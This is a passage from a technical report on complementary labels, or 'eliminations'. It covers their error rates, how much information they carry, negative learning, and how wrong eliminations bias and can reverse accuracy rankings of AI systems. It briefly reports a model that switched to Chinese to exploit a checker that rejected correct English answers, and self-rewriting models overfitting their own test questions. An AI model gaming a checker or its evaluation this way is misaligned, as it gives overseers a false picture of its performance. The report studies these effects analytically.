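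Shah and colleagues tested their main scheme on Mechanical Turk in three tasks (identifying languages, animals and textures), with more than 200 workers in each. Workers ticked two or three options in more than 40 percent of responses, so they were willing to express partial knowledge. Workers on the new scheme also answered differently from those who received a fixed bonus. But the statistical test combined the number of ticked options with whether the correct one was among them, so the difference does not show that workers ruled out the correct answer less often.

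Collectors can also make use of annotators' doubt by asking for confidence reports. An annotator can mark each elimination "certain" or "fairly sure", and the collector can use gold items to check how often eliminations with each label are wrong. If "certain" eliminations are wrong 5 percent of the time, the collector can use that figure instead of the annotator's own estimate, and can share it with the annotator.

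### What payment cannot repair

Penalties on gold items can also make careless workers pay attention, but they do little about unclear category boundaries. If two experts disagree about whether a clot in the lung counts as heart disease, paying them more will not settle it. The collector has to write a clearer definition or allow both answers.

Blind spots are harder to deal with, because annotators act on the probability they believe. Suppose a doctor gives a patient with unusual symptoms a 1 percent chance of heart disease when the real chance is 50 percent. With a cut-off of 5 percent, she rules out heart disease and expects to gain from doing so. With a cut-off below 1 percent, she would keep heart disease as an option, but she would also have to keep many other diagnoses that really are unlikely.

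A misinformed annotator who rules out the correct answer on gold items will lose money, but she will have seen no reason to answer differently. Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, analysed six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice tests and found that misinformed students always have a lower expected score than completely ignorant ones. A penalty can therefore reveal misinformation after she answers, but it cannot make her doubt her answer in time to prevent the error.

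A "not sure" option can make the remaining errors harder to notice. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 eliminations are wrong, 25 because annotators ignored their doubts and 15 because of a blind spot for unusual heart attacks. If annotators choose "not sure" in 200 doubtful cases, including those 25, the error rate falls from 4 percent to about 1.9 percent (15 of 800). The data look cleaner, but the remaining errors all concern the same kind of patient and were all made by annotators who were certain.

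Gold items can expose the problem only if they include such patients. These annotators would score very well on a few hundred textbook cases. Collectors therefore need to seek out unusual examples, show annotators the correct answers afterwards, and bring in people with different training, because annotators who share a blind spot will confirm one another's mistakes.

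## Why a wrong elimination differs from an ordinary wrong label

Eliminations are wrong less often than ordinary labels, but each one contains so little information that a few mistakes are enough to make a whole set of them useless.

### How many right labels make up for a wrong one

Suppose someone has to guess which of ten equally common classes a photograph belongs to. Without a label, the guess is right 10 percent of the time. A valid elimination leaves nine candidates and raises the chance to 11.1 percent, a gain of 1.1 points. A wrong elimination lowers it to zero, a loss of 10 points, because the guesser avoids the true class. One mistake therefore cancels the gain from nine valid eliminations, so the guesser gains nothing on average if one elimination in ten is wrong. This is why the chance threshold is 1/K for K classes.

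With ordinary labels, by contrast, a correct label changes the chance of picking the correct class more than a wrong one does. With ten classes, a correct label raises that chance from 10 to 100 percent, while a wrong one lowers it from 10 percent to zero. One correct label makes up for nine wrong ones, so ordinary labels become useless only when 90 percent of them are wrong. For K classes, that threshold is (K − 1)/K, the error rate of someone who names classes at random.

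| Number of options (K) | Eliminations become useless at | Ordinary labels become useless at |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% wrong | 50% wrong |
| 4 | 25% | 75% |
| 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 20 | 5% | 95% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |

The limit for ordinary labels also appears in the theory of training. *Active Negative Loss* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that with some loss functions, the formulas used to score a classifier's mistakes during training, the classifier that does best on the noisy labels also does best on correct ones, as long as fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. The proof assumes unlimited data and errors spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong classes. In an experiment with ten classes and 80 percent noise, one version of the paper's method kept improving on the training photographs while getting worse on new ones.

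### How much information survives the errors

Information theory allows a more exact comparison by measuring uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The figures below were calculated for this report, assuming ten equally common classes and annotators who spread both their valid eliminations and their errors evenly.

Before any label, there are ten equally likely classes, so the uncertainty is log₂ 10 = 3.322 bits. An error-free elimination leaves nine equally likely classes, or log₂ 9 = 3.170 bits, so it provides 0.152 bits of information.

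Now suppose that 3.93 percent of the eliminations are wrong, as in CLCIFAR10. The eliminated class keeps a probability of 3.93 percent, and each of the other nine has 96.07/9 = 10.67 percent. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.0393 log₂ 0.0393 − 9 × 0.1067 log₂ 0.1067 = 0.184 + 3.101 = 3.284 bits.

The elimination now provides only 0.038 bits, so the errors have removed about three quarters of its information.

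For an ordinary label with the same error rate, the named class has a probability of 96.07 percent and each of the others 0.44 percent. The remaining uncertainty is 0.364 bits, so the label provides 2.958 of the original 3.322 bits, a loss of 11 percent. The ordinary label loses more bits than the elimination, but without errors it would provide about 22 times as many.

| Error rate (ten classes) | Information in an elimination | Share lost | Information in an ordinary label | Share lost |
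|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.152 bits | 0% | 3.32 bits | 0% |
| 1% | 0.103 | 32% | 3.21 | 3% |
| 2% | 0.074 | 51% | 3.12 | 6% |
| 3.93% | 0.038 | 75% | 2.96 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.024 | 84% | 2.88 | 13% |
| 10% | 0 | 100% | 2.54 | 24% |

The first few wrong eliminations do the most damage. When eliminations are always right, each one rules out a class for certain. An error rate of just 1 percent removes that certainty and a third of the information.

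Most of the difference between the two kinds of label arises because they become useless at different error rates. Eliminations become useless when 10 percent are wrong, so an error rate of 3.93 percent is 39 percent of the way to that limit. Ordinary labels are equally far towards their own limit when about 35 percent are wrong. At that rate they lose 62 percent of their information, which is much closer to the 75 percent that eliminations lose at 3.93 percent.

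Real annotators do better than this calculation suggests, because their habits add information. Mai, Chiang and colleagues measured 0.081 bits in the workers' ten-class labels, about twice the calculated 0.038. With twenty classes and an error rate of 2.80 percent, evenly spread eliminations would keep only 0.009 of the original 0.074 bits, but the workers' labels contained about 0.053. At a given error rate, an even spread conveys the least information, and any pattern in the choices can only help a collector who knows it.

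Such measurements run high because accidental patterns in a limited number of labels look like information. The effect is small with ten classes but large with 100, where Mai, Chiang and colleagues report 0.18 bits for error-free, evenly spread eliminations. The exact value is 0.0145 bits.

If 20 percent of ordinary ten-class labels are wrong, each still provides at least 1.97 bits of information, about 24 times as much as one of the workers' eliminations. Ruling out a class is easier than naming the right one, but probably not 24 times easier. Ordinary labels are therefore probably the better choice wherever annotators can supply them, and eliminations are useful mainly when nobody can name the right class.

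### When "not a ship" becomes evidence for a ship

Above the chance threshold, eliminations are informative again, but as evidence for the class they rule out. With ten equally common classes and evenly spread choices, as before, the share of ships among photographs labelled "not a ship" equals the elimination error rate, η.

| Elimination error rate (η) | Ships among the "not a ship" photographs | Each other class | Lean towards "ship" |
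|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11.1% | −0.11 |
| 3.93% | 3.9% | 10.7% | −0.07 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 25% | 25% | 8.3% | +0.17 |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | +1 |

The last column uses the formula (Kη − 1)/(K − 1), which Mai, Lin and Nguyen derive in *CAVA*. It measures the group's lean, meaning how far the group differs from an even mixture of all classes. Below the threshold, the lean is negative because ships are rarer in the group than in the whole collection. At the threshold, the group has the same mix of classes as the collection, so the label carries no information. Above it, ships are more common in the group than any other class, so "not a ship" is evidence that the photograph shows a ship.

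With ten classes, evenly spread eliminations that are wrong about 26 percent of the time contain as much information as faultless ones. A user who knew the error rate could treat the ruled-out class as the most likely answer, but a user who didn't would be systematically misled. When Mai, Lin and Nguyen trained a classifier on ten-class eliminations with 25 percent errors and no correction, it was right on 1.2 percent of the test photographs, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The training favoured classes that the labels seldom ruled out, and the true class was the one they ruled out most often. Accuracy estimates based on such labels are reversed in the same way.

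Mai, Lin and Nguyen point out that common tests with artificial errors lie above the threshold, while human error rates lie below it. At an artificial rate of 25 percent, a "not a ship" label makes a ship more likely, whereas at the workers' 4 percent it makes one less likely, so the artificial test is not just a harsher version of the human case. A method that treats "not a ship" photographs as examples of ships can therefore look successful in the artificial test and fail on labels from people.

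The rate of wrong eliminations can exceed the threshold for one kind of item even when the overall rate is low. If 30 percent of the eliminations on photographs of small fishing boats are "not a ship", and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes, "ship" is the class ruled out most often for those boats. More labels from the same annotators would strengthen the evidence against the correct class.

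### What a recognised mistake reveals

Discovering that "not a ship" is wrong reveals that the photograph shows a ship, which is as informative as a correct ordinary label. Discovering that the ordinary label "ship" is wrong rules out only one of the ten classes, as a valid elimination does. The first discovery provides 3.32 bits of information and the second 0.152. Wrong eliminations are therefore worth finding and reusing, provided that the search rarely flags valid ones by mistake.

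### Turning noisy labels into eliminations

Because eliminations have low error rates, some researchers have tried to use them to repair ordinary labels. Kim, Yim and colleagues did this in *NLNL* (2019) and called it negative learning. They started with labelled photographs, some of which had the wrong label. In each round of training, a program picked a random class other than the photograph's label, and the network learned that the photograph did not belong to that class. For example, if someone had labelled a photograph of a dog "car", the program might pick "bird" and train the network on "not a bird", which is true.

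Kim, Yim and colleagues argued that this lowers the risk of giving the network wrong information, because a random class is unlikely to be the true one. The error rate does fall. If a share ρ of the ordinary labels is wrong, a wrong elimination requires that the given label is wrong and that the program then draws the true class from the K − 1 others, so

η = ρ × 1/(K − 1) = ρ/(K − 1).

With ten classes, 30 percent wrong labels become 3.3 percent wrong eliminations. But the rate for random eliminations is lower by the same factor:

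ρ ÷ (K − 1)/K = Kρ/(K − 1), and ρ/(K − 1) ÷ 1/K = Kρ/(K − 1).

A 30 percent error rate in naming and a 3.3 percent error rate in elimination are equally close to chance, because each is a third of the rate that random answers would produce (90 percent for naming and 10 percent for elimination).

For the mislabelled photographs alone, the eliminations are slightly worse than chance. The program never rules out "car" for the dog labelled "car", so it rules out "dog" one time in nine instead of one time in ten. Most of the eliminations are true, as Kim, Yim and colleagues said, but together they rule out every class except "car", so they still favour the wrong label.

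Converting an ordinary label into an elimination cannot add information. With 30 percent noise, an ordinary ten-class label contains about 1.49 bits, and a single elimination drawn from it contains about 0.047. Drawing a new elimination in every round gradually recovers the rest of the label's information, because the given label is the only class that is never eliminated.

### What negative learning can improve

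Any benefit must therefore come from the way the network learns from the labels. If p is the probability that the network gives to a class, ordinary training minimises −log p for the given class. Negative learning minimises −log(1 − p) for the drawn class. Averaged over all possible draws, its loss for a photograph is

−(1/(K − 1)) × the sum of log(1 − p) over all classes except the given one,

which depends only on the original label and the network's own predictions.

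The negative loss could help because it pushes the network much less strongly to replace a correct prediction with a wrong label. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 90 percent and "car" 1 percent for the dog labelled "car", and also gives "dog" 90 percent for a correctly labelled dog. Ordinary training raises the score of the given class with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that class. The strength is 0.99 for the mislabelled photograph and 0.10 for the correct one, and this roughly tenfold difference encourages the network to memorise the mistake. With the negative loss, the average strength is about 0.01 for both photographs, if the remaining probability is spread evenly.

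Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, also trace the effect to the loss. Label smoothing, a common technique, moves some of a label's weight from the named class to the others. They showed that learning from complementary labels of this kind corresponds to the opposite operation on the same noisy labels. In their three-class example, a label with weights of 1, 0 and 0 becomes 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1. They found this most useful at high error rates, because wrong labels already blur the network's predictions and the negative weights counteract this.

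The gentler pull slows learning. At the start of training with K classes, the average pull towards a correct label is 1/(K(K − 1)), or 1/90 with ten classes and 1/9,900 with 100. Kim, Yim and colleagues had to draw 110 random classes for each photograph at a time before the network could learn 100 classes in the same number of training rounds. Even with ten classes, training failed when 80 percent of the labels were wrong. At that noise rate, 8.9 percent of eliminations are wrong, which is close to the chance threshold, but other methods still reached up to 68 percent accuracy from the same ordinary labels.

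Much of the method's success came from two further steps. After negative learning, the network continued training only on photographs whose given label it considered more likely than chance, and then switched to ordinary training on those whose label it gave more than 50 percent. A last stage relabelled the photographs that it still distrusted. Kim, Yim and colleagues tested what happened without the two selection steps:

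| Wrong ordinary labels | Ordinary training | Negative learning and relabelling | With both selection steps as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 72.2% | 87.3% | 93.8% |
| 45% | 55.3% | 72.5% | 91.2% |

The third column suggests that negative learning helps, but the comparison favours it because ordinary training had no relabelling stage. At the higher noise rate, the selection steps added as much as all the earlier steps combined. Without them, the network had too little confidence in most labels, so the 50 percent cut-off marked 89 percent of the photographs as mislabelled when only 45 percent were.

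Kim, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Negative and Positive Learning for Noisy Labels*, traced this weakness to cases where the drawn class happened to be the true one. If the network correctly gives "dog" a probability p of 0.9 and the program draws "dog", the negative loss pushes the score down with a strength of 0.9. They multiplied the loss by 1 − p, which reduces the push to 0.09. This protects confident predictions, including wrong ones.

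Later methods are more selective about which classes to rule out. *Adaptive Integration of Partial Label Learning and Negative Learning* (2023) rules out the classes that seem least likely to be true instead of drawing them at random. Unlike a random draw, this choice can add new information because it relies on what the network has learned from other photographs, but it can also reproduce the network's systematic errors.

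*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses negative learning only for photographs that appear to belong to none of the available classes, such as a teapot in a collection of animal photographs. Every elimination is valid if that judgment is correct, because the true answer is not among the options, but if the photograph does show one of the animals, the eliminations can again rule out the right one.

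## How wrong eliminations distort an accuracy estimate

Eliminations alone are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right if none of them is wrong. When annotators rule out some of the correct answers, the estimate usually comes out too low, and it falls furthest for the most accurate systems. If the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern, a worse system can score higher than a better one.

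### The estimator

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and annotators correctly eliminate one option per question, with each of the three wrong options equally likely to be eliminated. The system's answer can match the eliminated option only when the answer is wrong, and it then matches one time in three. If 67 answers match, the system probably got about 200 questions wrong, so its accuracy is about 80 percent.

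With K options, a wrong answer matches the eliminated option with probability 1/(K − 1), so each match stands for K − 1 mistakes. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoids the eliminated option, its estimated accuracy is

1 − (K − 1)(1 − q) = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Yin and colleagues proved that this estimate is correct on average if every elimination is valid and all wrong options are equally likely to be eliminated. The formula is a special case of a result in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2019). In that paper, Ishida, Niu and colleagues showed how to calculate a classifier's average loss from eliminations for any loss function, partly so that researchers could choose between classifiers without any ordinary labels.

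Multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies the luck of the draw. With n eliminations and a true accuracy of A, the variance of the estimate is

(A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n,

compared with A(1 − A)/n for ordinary labels. Matching the precision of ordinary labels therefore takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many eliminations. For a system with 80 percent accuracy, that is 3.5 times as many with four options and 11 times as many with ten. A small sample can even produce a negative accuracy. A system that avoids the eliminated option on only 60 percent of four-option questions gets an estimate of −20 percent.

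Yin and colleagues' experiments support this. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, answered 78.0 percent of 9,795 ten-option questions correctly. Estimates from 300 eliminations averaged 77.0 percent over three runs, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. With enough eliminations to match the precision of 300 ordinary labels, the average was 75.7 percent and the standard deviation 2.2 points. Combining 300 ordinary labels with nine times as many eliminations, and giving more weight to the more precise estimate, gave an average of 78.0 percent.

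The estimator also worked on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, where eliminations gave an accuracy estimate of 68.8 percent and ordinary labels gave 70.4 percent. It was much less reliable on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where eliminations gave 10.8 percent, with a standard error of about 16 points, and ordinary labels gave 19.4 percent.

All these eliminations came from answer keys, so the results confirm the arithmetic but do not show what happens when an expert is wrong. The bias formulas below are not in Yin and colleagues' paper but follow from its estimator in a few lines of algebra.

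### Errors unrelated to the system's answers

Suppose a share η of the eliminations is wrong, and that these errors are no more common on questions the system gets right than on those it gets wrong. A wrong elimination names the true answer, so the system matches it exactly when the system is right. This happens on a share ηA of all questions. The system matches a valid elimination on a share (1 − η)(1 − A)/(K − 1). Since each match counts as K − 1 mistakes, the expected estimate is

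1 − (K − 1)ηA − (1 − η)(1 − A) = (1 − Kη)A + η.

Wrong eliminations lower the estimated accuracy of even a perfect classifier. At the 3.93 percent error rate that Wang and colleagues measured for CLCIFAR10, about 39 of every 1,000 eliminations name the true class. A perfect classifier matches all 39, and the estimator counts each match as nine mistakes. That makes about 354 mistakes per 1,000, so the classifier scores 65 percent. With the 20 classes of CLCIFAR20 and an error rate of 2.80 percent, it scores 47 percent. Workers' preferences for certain words do not change these two figures, because a perfect classifier never matches a valid elimination.

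| Options (K) | Elimination error rate (η) | Perfect system | 80% accurate | 50% accurate | Guessing at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 97% | 78% | 49% | 25% |
| 4 | 5% | 85% | 69% | 45% | 25% |
| 10 | 1% | 91% | 73% | 46% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.93% | 65% | 52% | 34% | 10% |
| 20 | 2.80% | 47% | 38% | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 15% | −35% | −25% | −10% | 10% |

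Wrong eliminations pull every score towards 1/K, the accuracy of random guessing. While η is below 1/K, the systems stay in the right order, but the gaps between them shrink. At the CLCIFAR10 error rate, two systems with true accuracies of 90 and 80 percent appear only 6 points apart. When η equals 1/K, all systems score 1/K, and when it is higher, better systems score lower.

A negative accuracy estimate is obviously wrong, but 65 percent is an ordinary result for a mediocre classifier. Readers cannot tell from that score alone whether the classifier or the annotators made the mistakes.

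### The same errors in an ordinary answer key

A wrong ordinary label lowers a perfect system's score by one question, instead of the K − 1 questions for a wrong elimination. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that if a share ε of the labels is wrong, a perfect classifier scores 1 − ε and no classifier has a higher expected score. With an error rate of 3.93 percent, a perfect classifier would therefore score about 96 percent.

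Comparing the two at equal error rates slightly favors ordinary labels, because ordinary labels for such photographs are wrong more often than eliminations, about 20 percent of the time with ten classes and 26 percent with twenty. Even with those error rates, a perfect classifier would score about 80 and 74 percent on ordinary labels, well above the 65 and 47 percent it gets from eliminations.

Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that errors depend on no feature of the item other than its true class, and that for each class the correct label is more common than any particular wrong one. For eliminations, the second condition becomes that annotators rule out the true class less often than any other class. This can fail even when η is low, because people rarely rule out a class that resembles the true one. Suppose that, for photographs of cats, 4 percent of the eliminations are "not a cat" and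 only 2 percent are "not a dog". With ten classes, a system that recognises every cat would have an estimated accuracy of 64 percent on these photographs, while one that calls every cat a dog would have an estimated accuracy of 82 percent.

### More labels do not help

Collecting more eliminations makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias. With four options, a true accuracy of 80 percent and an η of 1 percent, the expected estimate is 77.8 percent, which is 2.2 points too low. With 300 eliminations, the standard error is 4.5 points, so the bias is hard to notice. (The variance formula above gives 4.3 points because it assumes that every elimination is valid and so omits the noise from wrong ones.) The standard error falls to 2.2 points at roughly 1,270 eliminations, and beyond that the bias is larger than the standard error. With 10,000 eliminations, a typical 95 percent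 confidence interval runs from about 76.3 to 79.3 percent, which excludes the true accuracy.

With ten options and the CLCIFAR10 error rate, the bias for the same system is 27.5 points, which exceeds the standard error once there are about 54 labels or more.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) reports a similar problem with calibration error, which measures how far a system's stated confidence is from its accuracy. Neither a larger sample nor a majority vote among annotators removes the bias in general.

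### When a system shares the annotators' blind spots

So far we have assumed that annotators' errors are unrelated to the system's answers. This is plausible for misclicks but less so for blind spots, because the system may have learned from the same textbooks as the annotators, or from records written by the same kind of expert.

Let c be the system's accuracy on the wrongly eliminated items alone. It matches wrong eliminations on a share ηc of all items. On the validly eliminated items it makes mistakes on a share 1 − η − (A − ηc) of all items, and the estimator counts those correctly on average. The expected estimate is therefore

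1 − (K − 1)ηc − (1 − η − A + ηc) = A + η(1 − Kc),

so the bias is η(1 − Kc). Putting c = A gives the earlier formula again.

The bias is positive only if c, the system's accuracy on the wrongly eliminated items, is below 1/K. With ten options, that means the system gets fewer than one in ten of these items right. The estimate can be at most η too high, which happens if the system gets them all wrong, but it can be as much as (K − 1)η too low if the system gets them all right. With ten options and an error rate η of 4 percent, the bias can range from +4 to −36 percentage points.

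Medical researchers face a similar problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect older one. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that errors in the reference usually make accuracy look too low if they are independent of the new test's errors, but can make it look too high if the two are strongly correlated. Wrong eliminations can understate accuracy by an unusually large amount.

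### How rankings reverse

Wrong eliminations distort accuracy estimates most when one of two systems makes the annotators' mistakes more often than the other. Suppose two systems each diagnose 1,000 patients, with ten possible diagnoses. Doctors have wrongly ruled out a heart attack in 40 patients, all with unusual symptoms. System X detects most of these heart attacks, while System Y, which was trained on the same doctors' records, misses them all.

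| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Correct among the 40 wrongly eliminated | 36 | 0 |
| Mistakes among the other 960 | 96 | 160 |
| Matches with wrong eliminations | 36 | 0 |
| Expected matches with valid eliminations | 10.7 | 17.8 |
| Estimated accuracy | 58% | 84% |

System X makes half as many mistakes as System Y but scores 26 points lower. System X's 36 correct diagnoses of unusual heart attacks count as 324 mistakes.

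In general, the difference between two estimates equals the true difference in accuracy minus Kη times the difference in c. A blind spot can therefore reverse a true lead of up to Kη. This is 40 points in the example, and 4 points with four options and an error rate of 1 percent. Leading AI systems are often less than 4 points apart, so even a 1 percent error rate can rank the wrong one first.

*A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulates a comparison of two medical tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated difference in their accuracy was strongly biased only if one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not.

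Nobody seems to have measured such a reversal with real eliminations, but faulty answer keys have caused them. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, studied a test in which a system picks the meaning of a word in context, such as "bank" as a riverside or an institution. They scored the same answers against an old key and against a corrected one:

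| System | Old key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6% | 85.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 94.9% |

SANDWiCH, a specialised system trained on labelled text, led on the old answer key but trailed by about ten points on the corrected one. A likely explanation is that its training labels shared errors with the old key. A language model that disagreed with a faulty label was, in Philippov and colleagues' words, "penalized for being right". When they corrected the training labels of three other specialised systems and retrained them, about half the gap to the language models disappeared.

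The last round of corrections could have favoured GPT-5.5, which had helped to select the labels that human experts reviewed. But Claude Fable 5, released after that selection, gained almost as much from the corrections. The corrected labels were also ordinary labels, where a correct answer to a mislabelled question lowers the estimated number of correct answers by one, rather than by K − 1 as with eliminations.

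### When the annotators are AI models

AI models used to eliminate options will probably make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options independently and at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

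They also used some of the models to judge the others, treating the judge's own answers as the key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

Human judges have the same limit, as *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* points out for search engines. If a system is better than the judgments used to score it, the evaluation cannot distinguish it from a worse one, and the best systems rank too low. The problem is most serious when testing AI systems that know more than the available experts, as Yin and colleagues intend to do, because those systems are the most likely to be right where an expert is wrong.

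### A smaller loss with yes-or-no questions

The figures so far treat η as given. In the yes-or-no procedure that Yin and colleagues propose, η depends on the miss rate β, and it becomes smaller as the number of options grows. This nearly cancels the factor K − 1. A perfect system's score falls short by

(K − 1)η = (K − 1)β/(K − 1 + β),

which is slightly less than β. With a miss rate of 10 percent, the loss is 9.7 points with four options and 9.9 with twenty. An ordinary answer key with 10 percent errors would cost the same system 10 points.

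In the earlier example of 4,000 four-option questions, experts who missed 10 percent of the true answers produced 3,100 eliminations, of which 100 were wrong. A perfect system would choose the eliminated option in those 100 cases. The estimator counts each of these choices as three mistakes, for a total of 300, or 9.7 percent of 3,100.

The answers that experts confirm reduce the loss further. For very accurate systems, Yin and colleagues' weighting formula gives confirmed answers and eliminations roughly equal weight. A perfect system makes no mistakes on the confirmed answers, so its combined score is only about β/2 too low.

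The procedure limits the damage from blind spots but does not remove it. If experts always reject the true answer for one kind of patient, who makes up 10 percent of the total, Kη is about 11 percent with ten options. The eliminations can then make the less accurate of two systems appear better, even when its true accuracy is up to 11 points lower. The confirmed answers do not correct this, because they include only patients whose condition the experts recognised, so a system with the same blind spot scores too well on those too.

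Experts' miss rates can also be substantial. Emergency doctors in Body's study missed 4.9 percent of heart attacks even when they had an electrocardiogram to go with their judgment. At that rate, wrong eliminations would lower a perfect diagnostic system's measured accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

### Choosing a system by its score

Developers often test many versions of a system and keep the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, even when the labels are perfect, because that version won partly by luck. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that scoring the best of three variants on the same data used to choose it inflated the score by 1.5 points, and choosing the best of 50 inflated it by 4 points. When two equally good systems had different numbers of variants, the one with more variants won 71 to 88 percent of the time.

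In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. By the end, the models scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on new ones when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

Eliminations make this problem worse because they are noisier. Suppose a developer compares 16 versions, all with 80 percent accuracy, on 120 four-option questions. If chance affects each score independently, the highest score is on average 1.77 standard errors above the true accuracy, according to Hu and Tang. That is about 6 percentage points with ordinary labels and 12 with eliminations. Scores on the same questions are partly correlated, so the real inflation would be smaller.

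Yin and colleagues used eliminations in this way to score designs in two search programs, ADAS and AFlow. The programs tried different ways of organising several calls to a language model and kept those that scored best on 88 or 120 questions. The chosen designs did better than hand-made ones on three benchmarks, so even a noisy score can guide a search when the eliminations are valid. For a design with 47 percent accuracy, about what the searches reached on the hardest benchmark, one elimination for each of 88 questions gives a standard error of 12 points.

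Yin and colleagues also compared searches guided by the estimated accuracy with searches guided by q, the share of eliminated options avoided. ADAS reached 47.2 percent with q and 42.4 percent with the estimate on the hardest benchmark, but 61.6 percent with q and 67.8 percent with the estimate on the medical abstracts. They attribute this pattern to the estimate's greater variance. But the estimate rises linearly with q, so both give the same ranking of designs on the same labels. The difference must come from how the search programs use the numbers, or from chance. Because the rankings are the same, a developer cannot avoid a reversed ranking by using q instead.

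A developer can remove the inflation due to luck by testing the winner on new questions. But if the same annotators rule out answers to the new questions, their blind spots will distort the second score too. In the example of the two diagnostic systems, System Y would win the selection and then score just as well on the new patients.

### Optimising a system on its score

A search that makes many small changes to a system can gradually lead it to miss the same correct answers that the annotators miss. Correcting a mistake raises the score by one question's worth on average if the elimination was valid, but lowers it by K − 1 questions' worth if the annotator ruled out the correct answer. With ten options, a change that fixes nine ordinary mistakes and also recognises one unusual heart attack that an annotator wrongly ruled out leaves the expected score unchanged. If it recognises two, the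 expected score falls and the developer will probably reject the change.

A score of 100 percent goes to a system that is right everywhere except on the questions where annotators eliminated the correct answer. A search can move towards such a system only if those questions have something in common. Random mistakes have no pattern that carries over to new questions, so they mostly slow the search down.

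Research on training language models with faulty automatic checkers supports this distinction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise when a model cannot exploit them to earn a reward. It also describes a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. That model could avoid the penalty and still be right, but a multiple-choice question has only one correct option, so a system can avoid a wrong elimination only by giving a wrong answer.

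*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports training experiments with imperfect checkers for free-form answers. Training was delayed when the checkers made random errors or systematically rejected some correct answers, but final performance changed little. When they systematically accepted certain wrong answers, progress stalled or collapsed. A wrong elimination both rejects the correct answer and accepts every other answer, so these results suggest a risk for eliminations, but they don't show how large it is.

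## Correcting a contaminated accuracy estimate

Knowing the elimination error rate, η, is enough to remove the distortion exactly, as long as the annotators' errors are unrelated to the system's answers. But measuring η precisely enough often requires more ground-truth answers than measuring the system's accuracy directly.

### When the error rate is known

For a system with accuracy A and questions with K options, the expected uncorrected estimate is (1 − Kη)A + η. Solving for A gives the corrected accuracy:

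(estimate − η) / (1 − Kη).

With ten options and CLCIFAR10's 3.93 percent error rate, the expected uncorrected estimate for a system with 80 percent accuracy is 52.5 percent. Subtracting 3.93 leaves 48.6, and dividing that by 0.607 gives 80 again.

Dividing by 0.607 also multiplies the standard error by about 1.65. Wrong eliminations had already made the uncorrected estimate noisier, so the corrected estimate's standard error is 2.5 times what it would be with faultless eliminations. To get a standard error of one percentage point, the collector needs about 1,600 ordinary labels, 17,600 faultless eliminations or 110,000 eliminations with this error rate.

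Epidemiologists have used the same kind of correction since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It needs the test's sensitivity (the share of sick people who test positive) and its specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative):

(share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

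For eliminations, a correct answer corresponds to having the disease, and avoiding the eliminated option corresponds to testing positive. The sensitivity is then 1 − η and the specificity is (1 − η)/(K − 1), and substituting them gives the corrected accuracy above. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. With ten options, J is only 0.11 for error-free eliminations and 0.067 at the CLCIFAR10 error rate, because most wrong answers also avoid the eliminated option.

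Even with a good test, the corrected estimate can be very uncertain if the study that measured the test's error rates was small. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the example of a rapid HIV test with a J of 0.91. Of 225 pregnant women, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance arose because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

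The correction can also produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a specificity estimated from three labels made three of four corrected rates negative. For eliminations, a corrected accuracy well above 100 percent suggests that the assumed η is too high or that the annotators' errors are related to the system's answers.

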